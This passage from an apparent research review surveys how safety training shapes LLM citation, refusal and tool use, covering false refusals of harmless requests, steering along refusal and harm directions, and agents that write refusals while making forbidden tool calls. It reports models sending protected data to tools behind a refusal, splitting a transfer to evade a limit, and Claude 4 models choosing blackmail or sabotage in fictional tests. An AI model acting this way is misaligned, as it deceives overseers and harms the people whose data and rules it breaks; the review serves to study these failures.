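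Other results show that fine-tuning on examples can teach a model to cite sentences that support its statements. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares models on LongBench-Cite, a test of question answering over long documents that scores whether the cited sentences support each statement. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 19.7 out of 100 when prompted to cite. LongCite-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had fine-tuned on 45,000 examples, scored 72.0. Some of this gain may again come from learning the format, but a model could not reach 72 on this test by citing real sentences at random.

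Chuang and colleagues then trained LongCite-8B with a reward that comes closer to measuring whether the model used the source:

reward = log P(statement | cited text only) − log P(statement | everything except the cited text)

Suppose the model gives a statement a probability of 0.9 when given only the cited text and 0.3 when that text is missing. The reward is log(0.9 ÷ 0.3), or about 1.1. If the model already learned the fact in training, the probability without the cited text might be 0.85, and the reward would fall to about 0.06 even though the source supports the statement equally well.

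In one study, researchers sampled ten citations for each statement and trained the model to prefer the one with the highest reward. Since the best citations tended to be longer, they padded the rejected ones with random nearby sentences so that the model could not succeed just by citing more. The support score rose from 73.8 to 77.9, but they did not test whether the citations became more faithful. The method compares citations for the same statement, so it may do little to teach a model to leave out the citation when the statement came from memory.

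The same idea can produce examples for SFT. ContextCite removes random parts of the prompt to find which sentences influenced a statement. When Chuang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on citations chosen this way, it scored 65.7. The labels recorded which sentences influenced the model, which a human labeller could not see, just as a labeller could not see the model's own confidence that Eikema and colleagues used to build their hedging examples.

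Most citation rewards score only what is visible in the output. *RAG-RL* (2025) rewards a model for citing passages that the dataset marks as relevant and penalises it for citing others. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a deep research agent, uses a language model to judge whether each cited source is relevant and supports the claim. It also checks that the source is among those the agent retrieved. A claim with no citation loses points if the judge thinks it needs one. These rewards target invented and unsupported citations, but an agent can also earn them by writing a claim from memory and then finding a suitable source. They could therefore make citations more correct while encouraging this post-rationalisation.

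Khan and Bhuyan propose, but have not tried, adding their test to the reward, so that a model loses points whenever it cites a passage because of planted words. In their experiments they always put the words at the end of a passage, so training would need to vary the position, or a model might learn only to ignore the last few words.

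## What refusal examples teach about harm

Refusal should be the easiest of these behaviours to teach from examples, because a labeller can usually see whether a request is harmful. But an example doesn't show which feature of the request called for the refusal. If many of the harmful requests in the training data contain words such as "kill" or "bomb", a model can fit much of the data by refusing whenever such a word appears. It may then refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. Researchers call the refusal of a harmless request a *false refusal*. False refusals of questions that only look alarming are good evidence of what triggers a model's refusals.

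### Separating the phrase from the reason

Refusals written for training usually combine a stock phrase, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", with a reason. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) found this pattern in 1,922 of the 2,163 responses in a public safety dataset. To learn what each part teaches, they took 256 responses from the dataset and had a language model move or remove the phrase, or remove or reword the reason, while changing as little else as possible. They mixed each version with 1,024 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned four pre-trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

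After training on the refusal phrase and reason together, Llama 3.1 8B refused to explain how to blow up a house. It also refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, saying this might cause harm or damage. After training on the reasons alone, it responded to the house question with a warning that this is illegal and can kill people, and it explained how to inflate the balloon.

The table shows how often the same model complied after each kind of training. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful requests, while XSTest-Safe and OKTest contain harmless questions worded like harmful ones.

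| Refusals in the training data | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) | XSTest-Safe (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase, then reason | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Phrase only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Reason, then phrase | 2% | 4% | 60% | 54% |
| Reason only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Reason only, in general terms | 3% | 2% | 66% | 60% |
| Reason only, naming the request | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

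Every version refused at least 94 per cent of the harmful requests, so testing only those requests would have shown little difference between the versions. With AdvBench as the harmful set and XSTest-Safe as the harmless one, discrimination is 0.98 − 0.61 = 0.37 for the phrase and reason together, 0.69 for the reason alone and 0.76 for a reason that names the request. For example, a reason that names the request is that counterfeiting money is illegal, while the general reason is only that "this kind of behavior" is illegal.

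Removing the phrase reduced safety slightly, though perhaps by less than the table suggests. On MaliciousInstruct, compliance rose from 2 per cent to 6 with the reason alone and to 5 with the more specific reason. With GPT-5.1 as the judge instead of Llama 3.3 70B, these three figures became 0, 2 and 1 per cent, while the large differences on XSTest-Safe remained. On four further sets, which include harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals, Llama 3.1 8B complied 20 per cent of the time after training on reasons alone and 21 per cent after training on the phrase and reasons together.

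Length doesn't explain the difference either. When the reasons were cut to one sentence, they were about as long as the stock phrases but still led to far fewer false refusals. The pattern also held in models of 2 to 72 billion parameters and with up to 2,048 safety examples.

### Why a fixed opening does harm

A model trained to refuse with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" only has to learn when to write it. For that it needs some feature that harmful requests share, and alarming words are often enough. If each refusal instead gives a reason specific to the request, the model has to use more of what the request says. For example, to write about counterfeiting, it must use the part of the request that mentions counterfeiting.

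Kim and Kim tested this explanation by putting "Thank you for asking!" before every reason. The phrase is not a refusal, yet compliance on XSTest-Safe fell from 71 to 44 per cent, almost as low as with the stock refusal. Replacing the stock refusal with 15 differently worded ones raised compliance from 39 to 55 per cent. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from repeating the same opening, whatever it says.

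They also blanked out parts of each question in turn, measured how much the model's uncertainty about its first word changed, and sorted the results by hand. For the model trained on both parts, the influence came mainly from alarming words in 48 of 79 XSTest-Safe questions and from words that carried the meaning in only 7. For the model trained on reasons alone, it came mainly from words that carried the meaning in 78.

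In another experiment, they used the phrase only when the training request contained one particular word, as about 51 of the 256 requests did. The table shows compliance with 50 new harmless questions for each word.

| Word in the question | No phrase in training | Phrase tied to this word | Phrase tied to another word |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 70% | 80–86% |
| kill | 82% | 76% | 80–86% |
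| money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| steal | 64% | 52% | 64–70% |
| shoot | 88% | 72% | 88–90% |

Compliance was lowest for each word when the phrase had been tied to it, which is direct evidence that a phrase can attach to a word. The effect is modest, though, and 6 points is only three questions. The largest fall, on questions about money, was also the least specific to the word. Most of that fall occurred whichever word the phrase was tied to, so something other than the word "money" must have caused most of it.

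A stock phrase can have the same effect without any fine-tuning. Kim and Kim put a few examples, including two refusals, in the prompt of the pre-trained Llama model. The model complied with 52 per cent of XSTest-Safe prompts when the refusals contained a stock phrase and reasons, and 81 per cent when they contained only reasons. This makes it less likely that the effect is specific to how fine-tuning changes the weights. The model seems to learn the wrong rule from the examples themselves.

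### A change in the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) had already found evidence that safety training acts mainly on the opening of a response. They compared Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their safety-trained versions. Given 330 harmful requests, the safety-trained Llama began 96.1 per cent of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the safety-trained Gemma began 96.7 per cent with "I am unable".

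To find where training had changed the models, Qi and colleagues ran both versions over the same texts, each a harmful request followed by a harmful answer. At every token they calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL = Σ P_trained(w) × log [P_trained(w) ÷ P_base(w)]

The sum runs over every possible next token *w*, given the request and the answer so far. The divergence is 0 when the trained and base models give identical probabilities. Suppose the trained model gives a refusal word a probability of 0.9, the base model gives it 0.1, and all other words are treated as one outcome. The divergence is then 0.9 × log 9 + 0.1 × log (1/9), or about 1.76. If the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.45, the divergence is about 0.005.

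In both pairs of models, the divergence was much higher in the first few tokens than later. Protection concentrated in the opening words is fragile because training has changed little in the rest of the response.

Starting a response with a refusal phrase can make harmful content much less likely, even in a model without safety training. When Qi and colleagues made the base models begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent for Llama and from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent for Gemma. The models had learned in pre-training that text opening with an apology seldom goes on to help. Safety training can therefore succeed on an ordinary test just by making such openings more likely. The usual methods do not discourage this, because people rarely write examples in which an answer begins to comply and then stops. A model that almost always opens with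 a refusal also seldom produces the harmful openings that RL could penalise.

The measurement shows where training changed the probabilities in the response, but not what the change depends on. A model that weighs a request carefully and expresses the result entirely in its first word could produce the same curve as one that reacts to the word "bomb". Telling them apart requires testing them on harmless requests, like those Kim and Kim used, or examining the network's internal activity before the first word.

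### Writing the judgement down

A later method, *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), has the model write an assessment of what the user wants and whether helping could cause harm, then commit to complying or refusing, before it responds. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for refusing in conversations known to be harmful and complying in those known to be harmless, provided that a reply follows the decision.

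Ma and colleagues repeated the KL measurement by comparing the model before and after RL, with the same instructions to assess and decide. The change was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. The table compares the ordinary models with the fully trained ones. The figures for safe replies are averages over five sets of harmful conversations, and XSTest and XSB measure false refusals.

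| Model | Safe replies | False refusals on XSTest | False refusals on XSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, ordinary | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, ordinary | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

The models became much safer, but they also refused far more harmless requests. If we count every safe reply as a refusal, Qwen3 8B's discrimination between harmful and harmless requests rises from 0.39 to 0.67 with XSTest as the harmless set, but only from about 0.31 to 0.37 with XSB, which is harder. So when measured against XSB, much of the extra safety came from refusing more often in general.

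Spreading the change over a longer text also doesn't prove that the text contains the judgement. Safety suffered far less when Ma and colleagues removed the written assessment and kept the decision than when they did the reverse. They conclude that the defence depends more on the commitment to a decision than on the deliberation before it. An assessment can also be a marker if the model would have reached the same decision without it.

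### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Researchers look for a concept in a network's internal activity by averaging that activity over two groups of requests and taking the difference:

direction = average activity on harmful requests − average activity on harmless requests

*Steering* adds or subtracts a multiple of this direction in the model's activity while it runs. *HARC* (2026) describes how Arditi and colleagues used this method to find a refusal direction. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it stopped them refusing harmful ones. But the direction came from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so it could just as easily have been a signal for harm as for refusal.

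Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, told the two possibilities apart using cases where the model wrongly accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. They examined the model's activity at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the fixed tokens that close the user's message in the chat format.

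| Request | Activity at the end of the request resembles | Activity at the end of the prompt resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Harmful requests | Accepted requests |
| Harmless but refused | Harmless requests | Refused requests |

At the end of the request, the model's internal activity grouped by whether the request was harmful, and at the end of the full prompt it grouped by whether the model would refuse. Computing a direction at each point gave separate signals for harm and refusal. In Llama 2, the similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1, where 1 would mean they were the same.

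Steering along either the harm direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show that the two directions meant different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore told the model that a user wanted to make a cake and asked it to say whether this could cause harm, answering "Certainly" or "No". The unsteered model answered "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not change it. They conclude that the harm direction changes how the model judges the request, while the refusal direction mainly produces the language of refusal.

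The cake example is limited evidence about the refusal direction, because a refusal signal might also make "No" more likely. In a stronger example, a user wants to make a bomb. The unsteered model correctly answered "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No", which here means that the request is harmless. A signal for harm should not do that. The direction seems to push the model towards negative words even when they contradict the usual grounds for refusing.

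The result counts against the view that safety-trained models have only learned to react to alarming words, since these models had an internal signal that often correctly classified requests they wrongly refused. It also shows that a model may represent a request as harmless and still refuse it, much as Shi and colleagues' fine-tuned models kept a signal for unanswerable questions and still answered them.

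Fine-tuning can also change whether a model refuses while barely affecting its internal signal of harm. Zhao and colleagues report that models retrained to accept harmful requests still represented those requests as harmful. They used this signal to build a classifier that was competitive with Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained to detect unsafe content, and did especially well at recognising harmless requests that the model had refused. *HARC* proposes training models to link the internal directions for harmfulness and refusal.

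### What the refusal signal depends on

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) traced when such signals form in OLMo 3 7B, a model whose developers released copies from throughout its training. Directions that separate moral from neutral text had almost reached their final pre-trained form by the end of pre-training. SFT then rotated them by about 40 degrees, and later stages did not change them.

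The refusal direction, by contrast, came mostly from post-training. Its similarity to the nearest counterpart in the pre-trained model was only 0.155, about twice what chance would produce in that network, so the pre-trained model had only a faint precursor. The model had thus learned much about right and wrong before it learned to refuse, and post-training could have connected refusal to all of that knowledge, to part of it or to something else.

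Reblitz-Richardson took 42 pairs of matched requests, copied part of the network's activity from one request in each pair to the other, and measured how much of the response changed. The copied part began as a single harm direction and grew to cover the wider set of moral directions. As it grew, the model's moral judgements changed more and more, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about that of the harm direction alone. About three quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral directions.

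In OLMo 3, refusal follows a narrow signal for harm and makes little use of the model's broader moral knowledge. That signal can still depend on the meaning of the whole request rather than on single words. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, refusal drew on broad moral content, and the test on Qwen2.5 7B was too small to settle the question. The detailed experiment covers only OLMo 3, and the comparison across models is a consistency check.

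Directions computed from a network's activations on harmful and harmless requests can also reflect wording rather than meaning. They can separate new harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly even when the model has learned next to nothing. In *harmfulness directions in olmo*, an informal exploratory report on the same OLMo model, Maruyama and Pace found an AUROC of about 0.9 or higher close to the start of pre-training. Harmful and harmless datasets use different words, and an almost random network can tell words apart. When the researchers had the test requests reworded to keep the meaning but avoid the shared vocabulary, scores early in pre-training fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. Scores on the reworded requests rose as training went on and were high and stable by the end, so the trained model had probably learned something beyond the vocabulary.

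This caution applies less strongly to Zhao and colleagues' results. The signal placed the harmless requests that their models refused nearer to other harmless requests than to harmful ones. If the models refused those requests because of alarming words, a signal that tracked only such words would have placed them among the harmful ones.

### Refusing because of harm and abstaining out of ignorance

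"I can't help with that" and "I don't know" are worded similarly but apply in different situations. If the two share a mechanism inside the model, training one could affect the other. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares them using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set contains a harmful request the model should refuse, a similar one it cannot answer because the subject is invented or unverifiable, and an acceptable version of each.

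Subtracting the acceptable versions gave one direction for harm and one for ignorance. In six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the similarity between the two directions reached 0.70 to 0.79. A probe trained to recognise refusals for harm also recognised cases of ignorance with 80 to 86 per cent accuracy, but a probe trained on ignorance recognised refusals for harm with only 58 to 63 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50.

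The difference between the two kinds of refusal became prominent mainly in the last layers of the network. The shared direction favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between the directions separated words about available information from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues call this "commit-then-specify", meaning the model first commits to refusing and then settles on the grounds.

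If that is right, the model could decide to refuse first and add the stated reason afterwards, as it might add a citation to an answer it already has. But something must set off the refusal, and the model may register the grounds for it before the layers where they become visible. The difference between the two probes was already present in early layers. Two separate detectors that both lead to an apology could also produce the shared component.

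In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) made a similar comparison in Qwen3 4B and added ambiguous questions. The two questions in each pair share a template and differ only in the part that should cause the model to abstain. For ignorance, they replace the title in "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" with *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist. For ambiguity, they remove the year from a question about the 2006 film *Casino Royale*.

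The directions were much less alike than in Son and colleagues' study.

| Directions compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Ignorance and harm | 0.19 |
| Ambiguity and ignorance | 0.16 |
| Ambiguity and harm | 0.09 |

Steering along one direction could nevertheless affect the others. When Itai and colleagues subtracted the harm direction, the model stopped expressing doubt that a film had a character called Susie Trenton and named an invented actress in the role. Reducing refusals can therefore make a model more likely to make things up. Steering along the ambiguity direction, however, changed abstention due to ignorance but not refusal of harmful requests.

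Differences in method probably explain much of the gap between 0.19 and 0.70 or more. Son and colleagues used the same topics and templates for both kinds of refusal, reported the result from the layer where the directions agreed most, and kept only sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended. Itai and colleagues took their harmful requests and factual questions from unrelated datasets and compared the directions at the layers where steering worked best. The models also differed. It is too early to say how much the two kinds of refusal share in general. Son and colleagues' filtering also removed the false refusals and confident errors that matter most for judging how well a model distinguishes what it should refuse from what it should answer.

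### How much steering can establish

Steering can show that a model's internal activity affects its response, whereas a probe may find information that the model never uses. But steering doesn't show what the activity represents or whether the model normally relies on it. Itai and colleagues found that random directions had no effect, which rules out the possibility that any disturbance would have changed the model's behaviour, but they acknowledge that the meaning of their own directions is unresolved. Adding those directions also made the model abstain more often on questions it should have answered, so they don't specifically represent the condition that calls for abstaining.

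Similarity scores also need a baseline, because the similarity that chance can produce differs between parts of a network. At the token where OLMo 3 commits to a response, the activity varies in only about 15 effective dimensions, and Reblitz-Richardson found that chance alone could produce a similarity of up to about 0.41 there.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) shows most clearly that steering can produce a marker of refusal without the behaviour. Kazei used three methods to look for the direction behind "I don't know" in Qwen3 1.7B. The resulting directions were 50 to 81 degrees apart, so it makes little sense to speak of a single refusal direction in this model. Steering along any of them still turned most wrong answers into responses that opened like refusals, but only about a third of these responses went on to refuse. The rest drifted back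 to giving an answer.

Kazei then made the response start with the same opening words without altering the network's activity. About a third of the responses again became refusals, so steering had achieved no more than writing the first words would have. Steering in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers but left correct answers intact. The direction therefore seems to control how a response opens and not the knowledge behind it. In Gemma 2 2B, very strong steering produced complete refusals 87 per cent of the time, but weaker steering did so only 30 to 40 per cent of the time.

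Kazei also checked whether the network's activity predicts a coming refusal better than the question itself does. A probe on the activity distinguished refusals from wrong answers 7.4 points better than the best classifier that used only features of the question, and 16.3 points better in Gemma. In Llama 3.2 3B, the advantage on the same questions was too small to distinguish from noise. Without this comparison, all of the probe's accuracy would have looked like evidence of an internal decision.

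Qwen3 1.7B's refusals depended a good deal on the kind of question it was asked. All 147 were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions name a year. It refused no questions about earlier facts, even though it answered 156 of them incorrectly.

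## Refusing in words and acting through tools

A tool call is a structured command that a model writes for other software to carry out. In the prompt, the developer lists each available tool's name, purpose and inputs. To look up a patient, a hospital's AI assistant might write the name of a database tool and the input "patient_records". A program outside the model reads the command, runs the query and adds the result to the prompt, and the model then continues.

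A model's tool calls and its reply to the user are separate outputs, so it can write "I can't help with that" and request a patient's file in the same exchange. The reply looks like a refusal, but the harmful action goes ahead.

### Forbidden calls behind a written refusal

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, counted how often this happens. In February 2026 they tested six frontier models as assistants in six regulated fields, including medicine, finance and law. The tools were mock-ups that returned invented data. Most requests were for protected information, often worded to get past a model's refusals, and the rest were legitimate requests that served as a control. They ran each request under three system prompts (the developer's standing instructions): one neutral, one that stressed safety and one that encouraged tool use. This gave 17,420 usable results, 13,533 of them from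 harmful requests.

Fixed rules checked the tool and inputs of every call against a list of forbidden actions. A forbidden call counted even if a guard program then blocked it. The model's final message, after its last call, counted as safe if pattern matching found a refusal phrase in it and it contained none of the personal data planted in the mock records. A run counted towards the gap if the final message was safe but the model had made at least one forbidden call.

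The table gives percentages of runs with harmful requests, first under the neutral prompt and then under the one that stressed safety.

| Model | Made a forbidden call | Made a forbidden call but refused in the final text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 → 5 | 2 → 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 → 27 | 21 → 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67 → 43 | 4 → 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79 → 62 | 4 → 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70 → 36 | 8 → 6 |
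| GLM-4.7 | 77 → 40 | 7 → 4 |

A prompt that stressed safety reduced forbidden tool calls in all six models. But in 219 of about 4,500 runs with that prompt, the model both refused in writing and made a forbidden call. All six models did this at least once.

A model can have a small gap and still be unsafe, because a model that never refuses in text has a gap of zero. DeepSeek's gap was only 1 per cent under the prompt that encouraged tool use, yet it made forbidden calls in half of those runs. The gap can also grow as a model becomes safer. With the safety prompt, Grok and DeepSeek made fewer forbidden calls but had slightly larger gaps. The share of written refusals that came with a forbidden call shows how far a refusal can be trusted. Under the safety prompt, this share ranged from 1 per cent for Claude to 31 per cent for DeepSeek. For GPT-5.2 under the prompt that encouraged tool use,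 it was 79 per cent, or 211 of 266 refusals.

Some of the refusals counted here may be sincere, because the model writes its final text after making the tool calls. It may have fetched the records, seen what they contained and then declined to pass them on. The call is still a violation, since in a real system the query would already have run. Some runs are harder to explain this way, such as those in which GPT-5.2 wrote "[REDACTED]" in place of sensitive details in its text while sending the real details to a tool.

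Claude's low rate of forbidden calls comes largely from making few calls of any kind. Under the neutral prompt, it made no calls in 74 per cent of the runs with harmful requests. Among runs with at least one call, all six models were about equally unsafe, with only 11 to 24 per cent free of forbidden calls. Making no call is often the right response to a request for forbidden data, so leaving out the runs without calls removes Claude's successes. Cartagena and Teixeira therefore go too far in concluding that Claude's advantage is mainly tool avoidance and not better judgement. To tell the two apart, we would need to know how often Claude used its tools when the request was legitimate.

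### Requests refused in chat

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared separate runs instead of two outputs of the same run. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request came in three versions: a chat with no tools, an ordinary prompt with tools, and a prompt with tools and added pressure. Twenty fixed rules flagged unsafe calls, such as one that asks for protected health information or leaves out a required approval. Their main measure is

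harmful requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools ÷ harmful requests refused in chat

The measure leaves out requests that the model accepted in chat, because there was no refusal to carry over to tool use. Mistral 7B, for example, refused only 44 per cent of the harmful requests in chat, and an unsafe call on one of the others would not be surprising. Models are still not fully comparable, because a model that refuses only the most blatant requests is scored only on those.

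With ordinary tool prompts, models made an unsafe call on 10 to 52 per cent of the requests they had refused in chat. The table also shows how often each model made any call, using baseline figures from a later experiment in the same paper. If we treat withholding every call as the marker, we can use these figures to calculate a discrimination for actions.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe call after refusing in chat | Any call: harmful / harmless requests | Discrimination of withheld calls |
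|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 61% / 66% | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 39% / 51% | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 77% / 93% | 0.16 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 15% / 39% | 0.24 |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 12% / 42% | 0.30 |

In a baseline test, these models refused at most 1 per cent of harmless requests in chat, so their discrimination between harmful and harmless requests ranged from about 0.44 to 0.75. Discrimination was much lower when measured by withheld tool calls. Qwen3 14B used its tools almost as readily on harmful requests as on harmless ones. Between 67 and 96 per cent of the calls on harmful requests broke a rule.

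Command R's 10 per cent is the best result partly because the model seldom used its tools. In the main comparison, it made a call on only 11 per cent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also made a call on only 40 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 83 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B.

Some responses also contained both a refusal and an unsafe tool call. In one, Gemma 3 27B wrote that it could not retrieve a patient's record without a proper access request, and asked for the patient's ID. The same response included a call that used a made-up ID and turned on the option to include protected health information.

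### What restoring the refusal signal repaired

Gupta and colleagues then looked for an internal cause. They computed a direction in each model by comparing harmful with harmless chat requests, though this direction may capture more than refusal. Removing it made three of the models refuse less in chat, as expected, but made Qwen and Gemma refuse more.

In four of the five models, the signal was weaker with tools than in chat. A weak signal predicted an unsafe call in all five, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86. To test whether the weakening caused the unsafe calls, Gupta and colleagues reset the signal in each tool run to its strength in the matching chat run.

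This stopped 13 to 34 per cent of the unsafe calls in four models. It stopped 90 per cent in Gemma, but Gemma had made only about 40 unsafe calls in this test. In most of the repaired cases, the model made no call rather than a safer one. When a model still made a call, it was unsafe 80 to 96 per cent of the time. The signal therefore seems to influence whether a model acts, but to have little effect on how safely it acts.

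Strengthening the signal further didn't solve the problem, because in Mistral and Llama the strength that removed nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87 to 90 per cent of the calls on harmless requests. A gentler setting worked better in Mistral, cutting unsafe calls from 27 to 17 per cent of harmful requests without reducing harmless tool use. The results for Llama are less certain because its rate of unsafe calls before any intervention was 29 per cent in the main comparison but 61 per cent in the test that reset the signal.

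### The effect of a visible tool

Gupta and colleagues worded the chat and tool versions of their requests differently, since the tool versions named particular tools, so some of the gap could come from the wording. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) kept the user's request the same and changed only the surrounding instructions and tools. They tested eight models on AgentHarm, a public set of harmful tasks for AI agents. The table shows refusal rates for four of the models.

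| Model | Chat only | Told to act as an agent, no tools | Tools visible, told to reply in prose | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

Across all eight models, refusal fell by 15.5 to 84.4 points between the first condition and the last. Agent-style instructions alone had little consistent effect. Making the tools visible accounted for 23 to 62 per cent of the fall, even though the prompt told the model to answer in ordinary prose. The scoring differs between conditions. In chat, another model judged whether the response was a refusal, while with tools the test was whether the model called one of the functions needed for the harmful task. A model that tried to help but failed to make the call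 could therefore be scored as refusing, in which case the true fall would be larger than the measured one.

The models still had information about harm when tools were present. A direction computed from their activity in chat separated harmful from harmless tool requests with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91. But when the harm signal was equally strong, they refused less often with tools than in chat. The difference was largest for requests that registered as only mildly harmful.

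The pattern also appears with ordinary business rules. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested two models on money transfers, with rules that capped each transfer at $1,000 and banned splitting larger sums. Llama 3.1 70B never gave advice that broke the rules when it had no tools, but with tools it broke them or tried to in 63 per cent of the plainest cases, and in 85 per cent when the request described the transfer as an internal adjustment. In one example, the model without tools declined to send $2,000 because it exceeded the limit, but with tools it sent $1,000 twice. Mistral 7B sometimes broke the rules even in text-only responses, at rates of up to 18 per cent in some categories.

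### Whether training on text reaches the call

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that text and tool calls come from partly separate processes inside the model, and that safety training has mostly shaped the first. One of their arguments is weak. They say that safety prompts changed the models' text more readily than their tool calls, but their evidence that the calls didn't change comes from blocking calls, which is a different intervention. In their own results, the safety prompt reduced forbidden calls in every model.

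Comparing finished models cannot show where the gap comes from. Rodríguez and colleagues say the gap they found could have arisen in pre-training, instruction tuning, safety training or training to use tools. Finding out requires changing the training and measuring the tool calls again.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) studied written refusals in models that had one tool, which fetched a web page. Each of the 296 harmful requests gave a web address and asked the model to use the page for a harmful task. Each also had a harmless version that asked for a summary of the same page. Before training, a third of the tool calls the models made on harmful requests came with a written refusal in the same turn.

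They then fine-tuned seven models on 80 other harmful requests with short written refusals and 80 harmless instructions with normal answers. The training data contained no tools or tool calls. The marker for discrimination in the table is again a withheld tool call.

| Model | Calls on harmful requests | Calls on harmless requests | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 89.9% → 28.4% | 100% → 95.9% | 0.10 → 0.68 |
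| Hermes 3 8B | 84.5% → 29.7% | 99.7% → 94.9% | 0.15 → 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3% → 50.7% | 100% → 99.0% | 0.30 → 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% → 28.0% | 100% → 80.7% | 0.36 → 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.6% → 99.0% | 99.3% → 100% | 0.30 → 0.01 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 44.3% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 0.56 → 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8% → 0% | 95.3% → 0% | 0.88 → 0 |

In the first three models, calls on harmful requests fell by 61.5, 54.8 and 19.6 points, with little loss of harmless tool use. Text-only training had evidently changed whether these models acted. Llama 3.2 3B also made fewer calls on harmful requests, but it stopped making about a fifth of the harmless calls. In the last three models, the training damaged tool use. Qwen produced tool-call markers over and over, and the other two stopped calling the tool. Nawal and colleagues treat these three runs as failures of the training recipe rather than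 evidence about transfer.

An experiment on the models' internal activity gives the result some support. Nawal and colleagues computed the direction in that activity associated with refusing in text, with no tool present, then steered each model along it at the point where the model either makes a tool call or doesn't. Compared with steering along a random direction, this reduced calls by 71 points in Mistral Nemo, 33 in Hermes and 6 in Llama 3.1 8B. Of these three models, training had also reduced calls on harmful requests most in Mistral Nemo and least in Llama 3.1 8B. But steering raised calls by 12 points in Qwen, and the test was inconclusive in Llama 3.2 3B, where training had cut calls on harmful requests by 36 points. Writing a refusal and withholding a call therefore seem to rely on some of the same internal mechanisms, at least in some models.

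The training experiment is a pilot, with a single run per model. Its training refusals came from a set of only eight, and Kim and Kim found that repeated stock phrases teach models to react to alarming words. The trained models could have withheld tool calls because they were reacting to such words. Asking them to summarise a page would not test for this, because the request contains no alarming words. A fairer test would use legitimate requests on the same dangerous topics. Nawal and colleagues had written such requests, and six of the untrained models called the tool on nearly all of them, but the researchers report no results for these requests after the refusal training.

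A model can also comply with a harmful request without making a tool call. Before training, Mistral 7B made a call on only 7.8 per cent of the harmful requests, but when it made no call, it gave a harmful answer from memory 64.5 per cent of the time. Its very high starting discrimination in the table therefore greatly overstates its safety.

A related failure appeared in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes chose to blackmail an engineer or sabotage a competitor's work when tested as agents in fictional dilemmas. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats without tool calls. When the researchers added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to some of the training chats, harmful actions in the tests declined slightly faster. The tools were never useful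 for the request, so the model did not have to practise using them. Because the tools and system prompts changed together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

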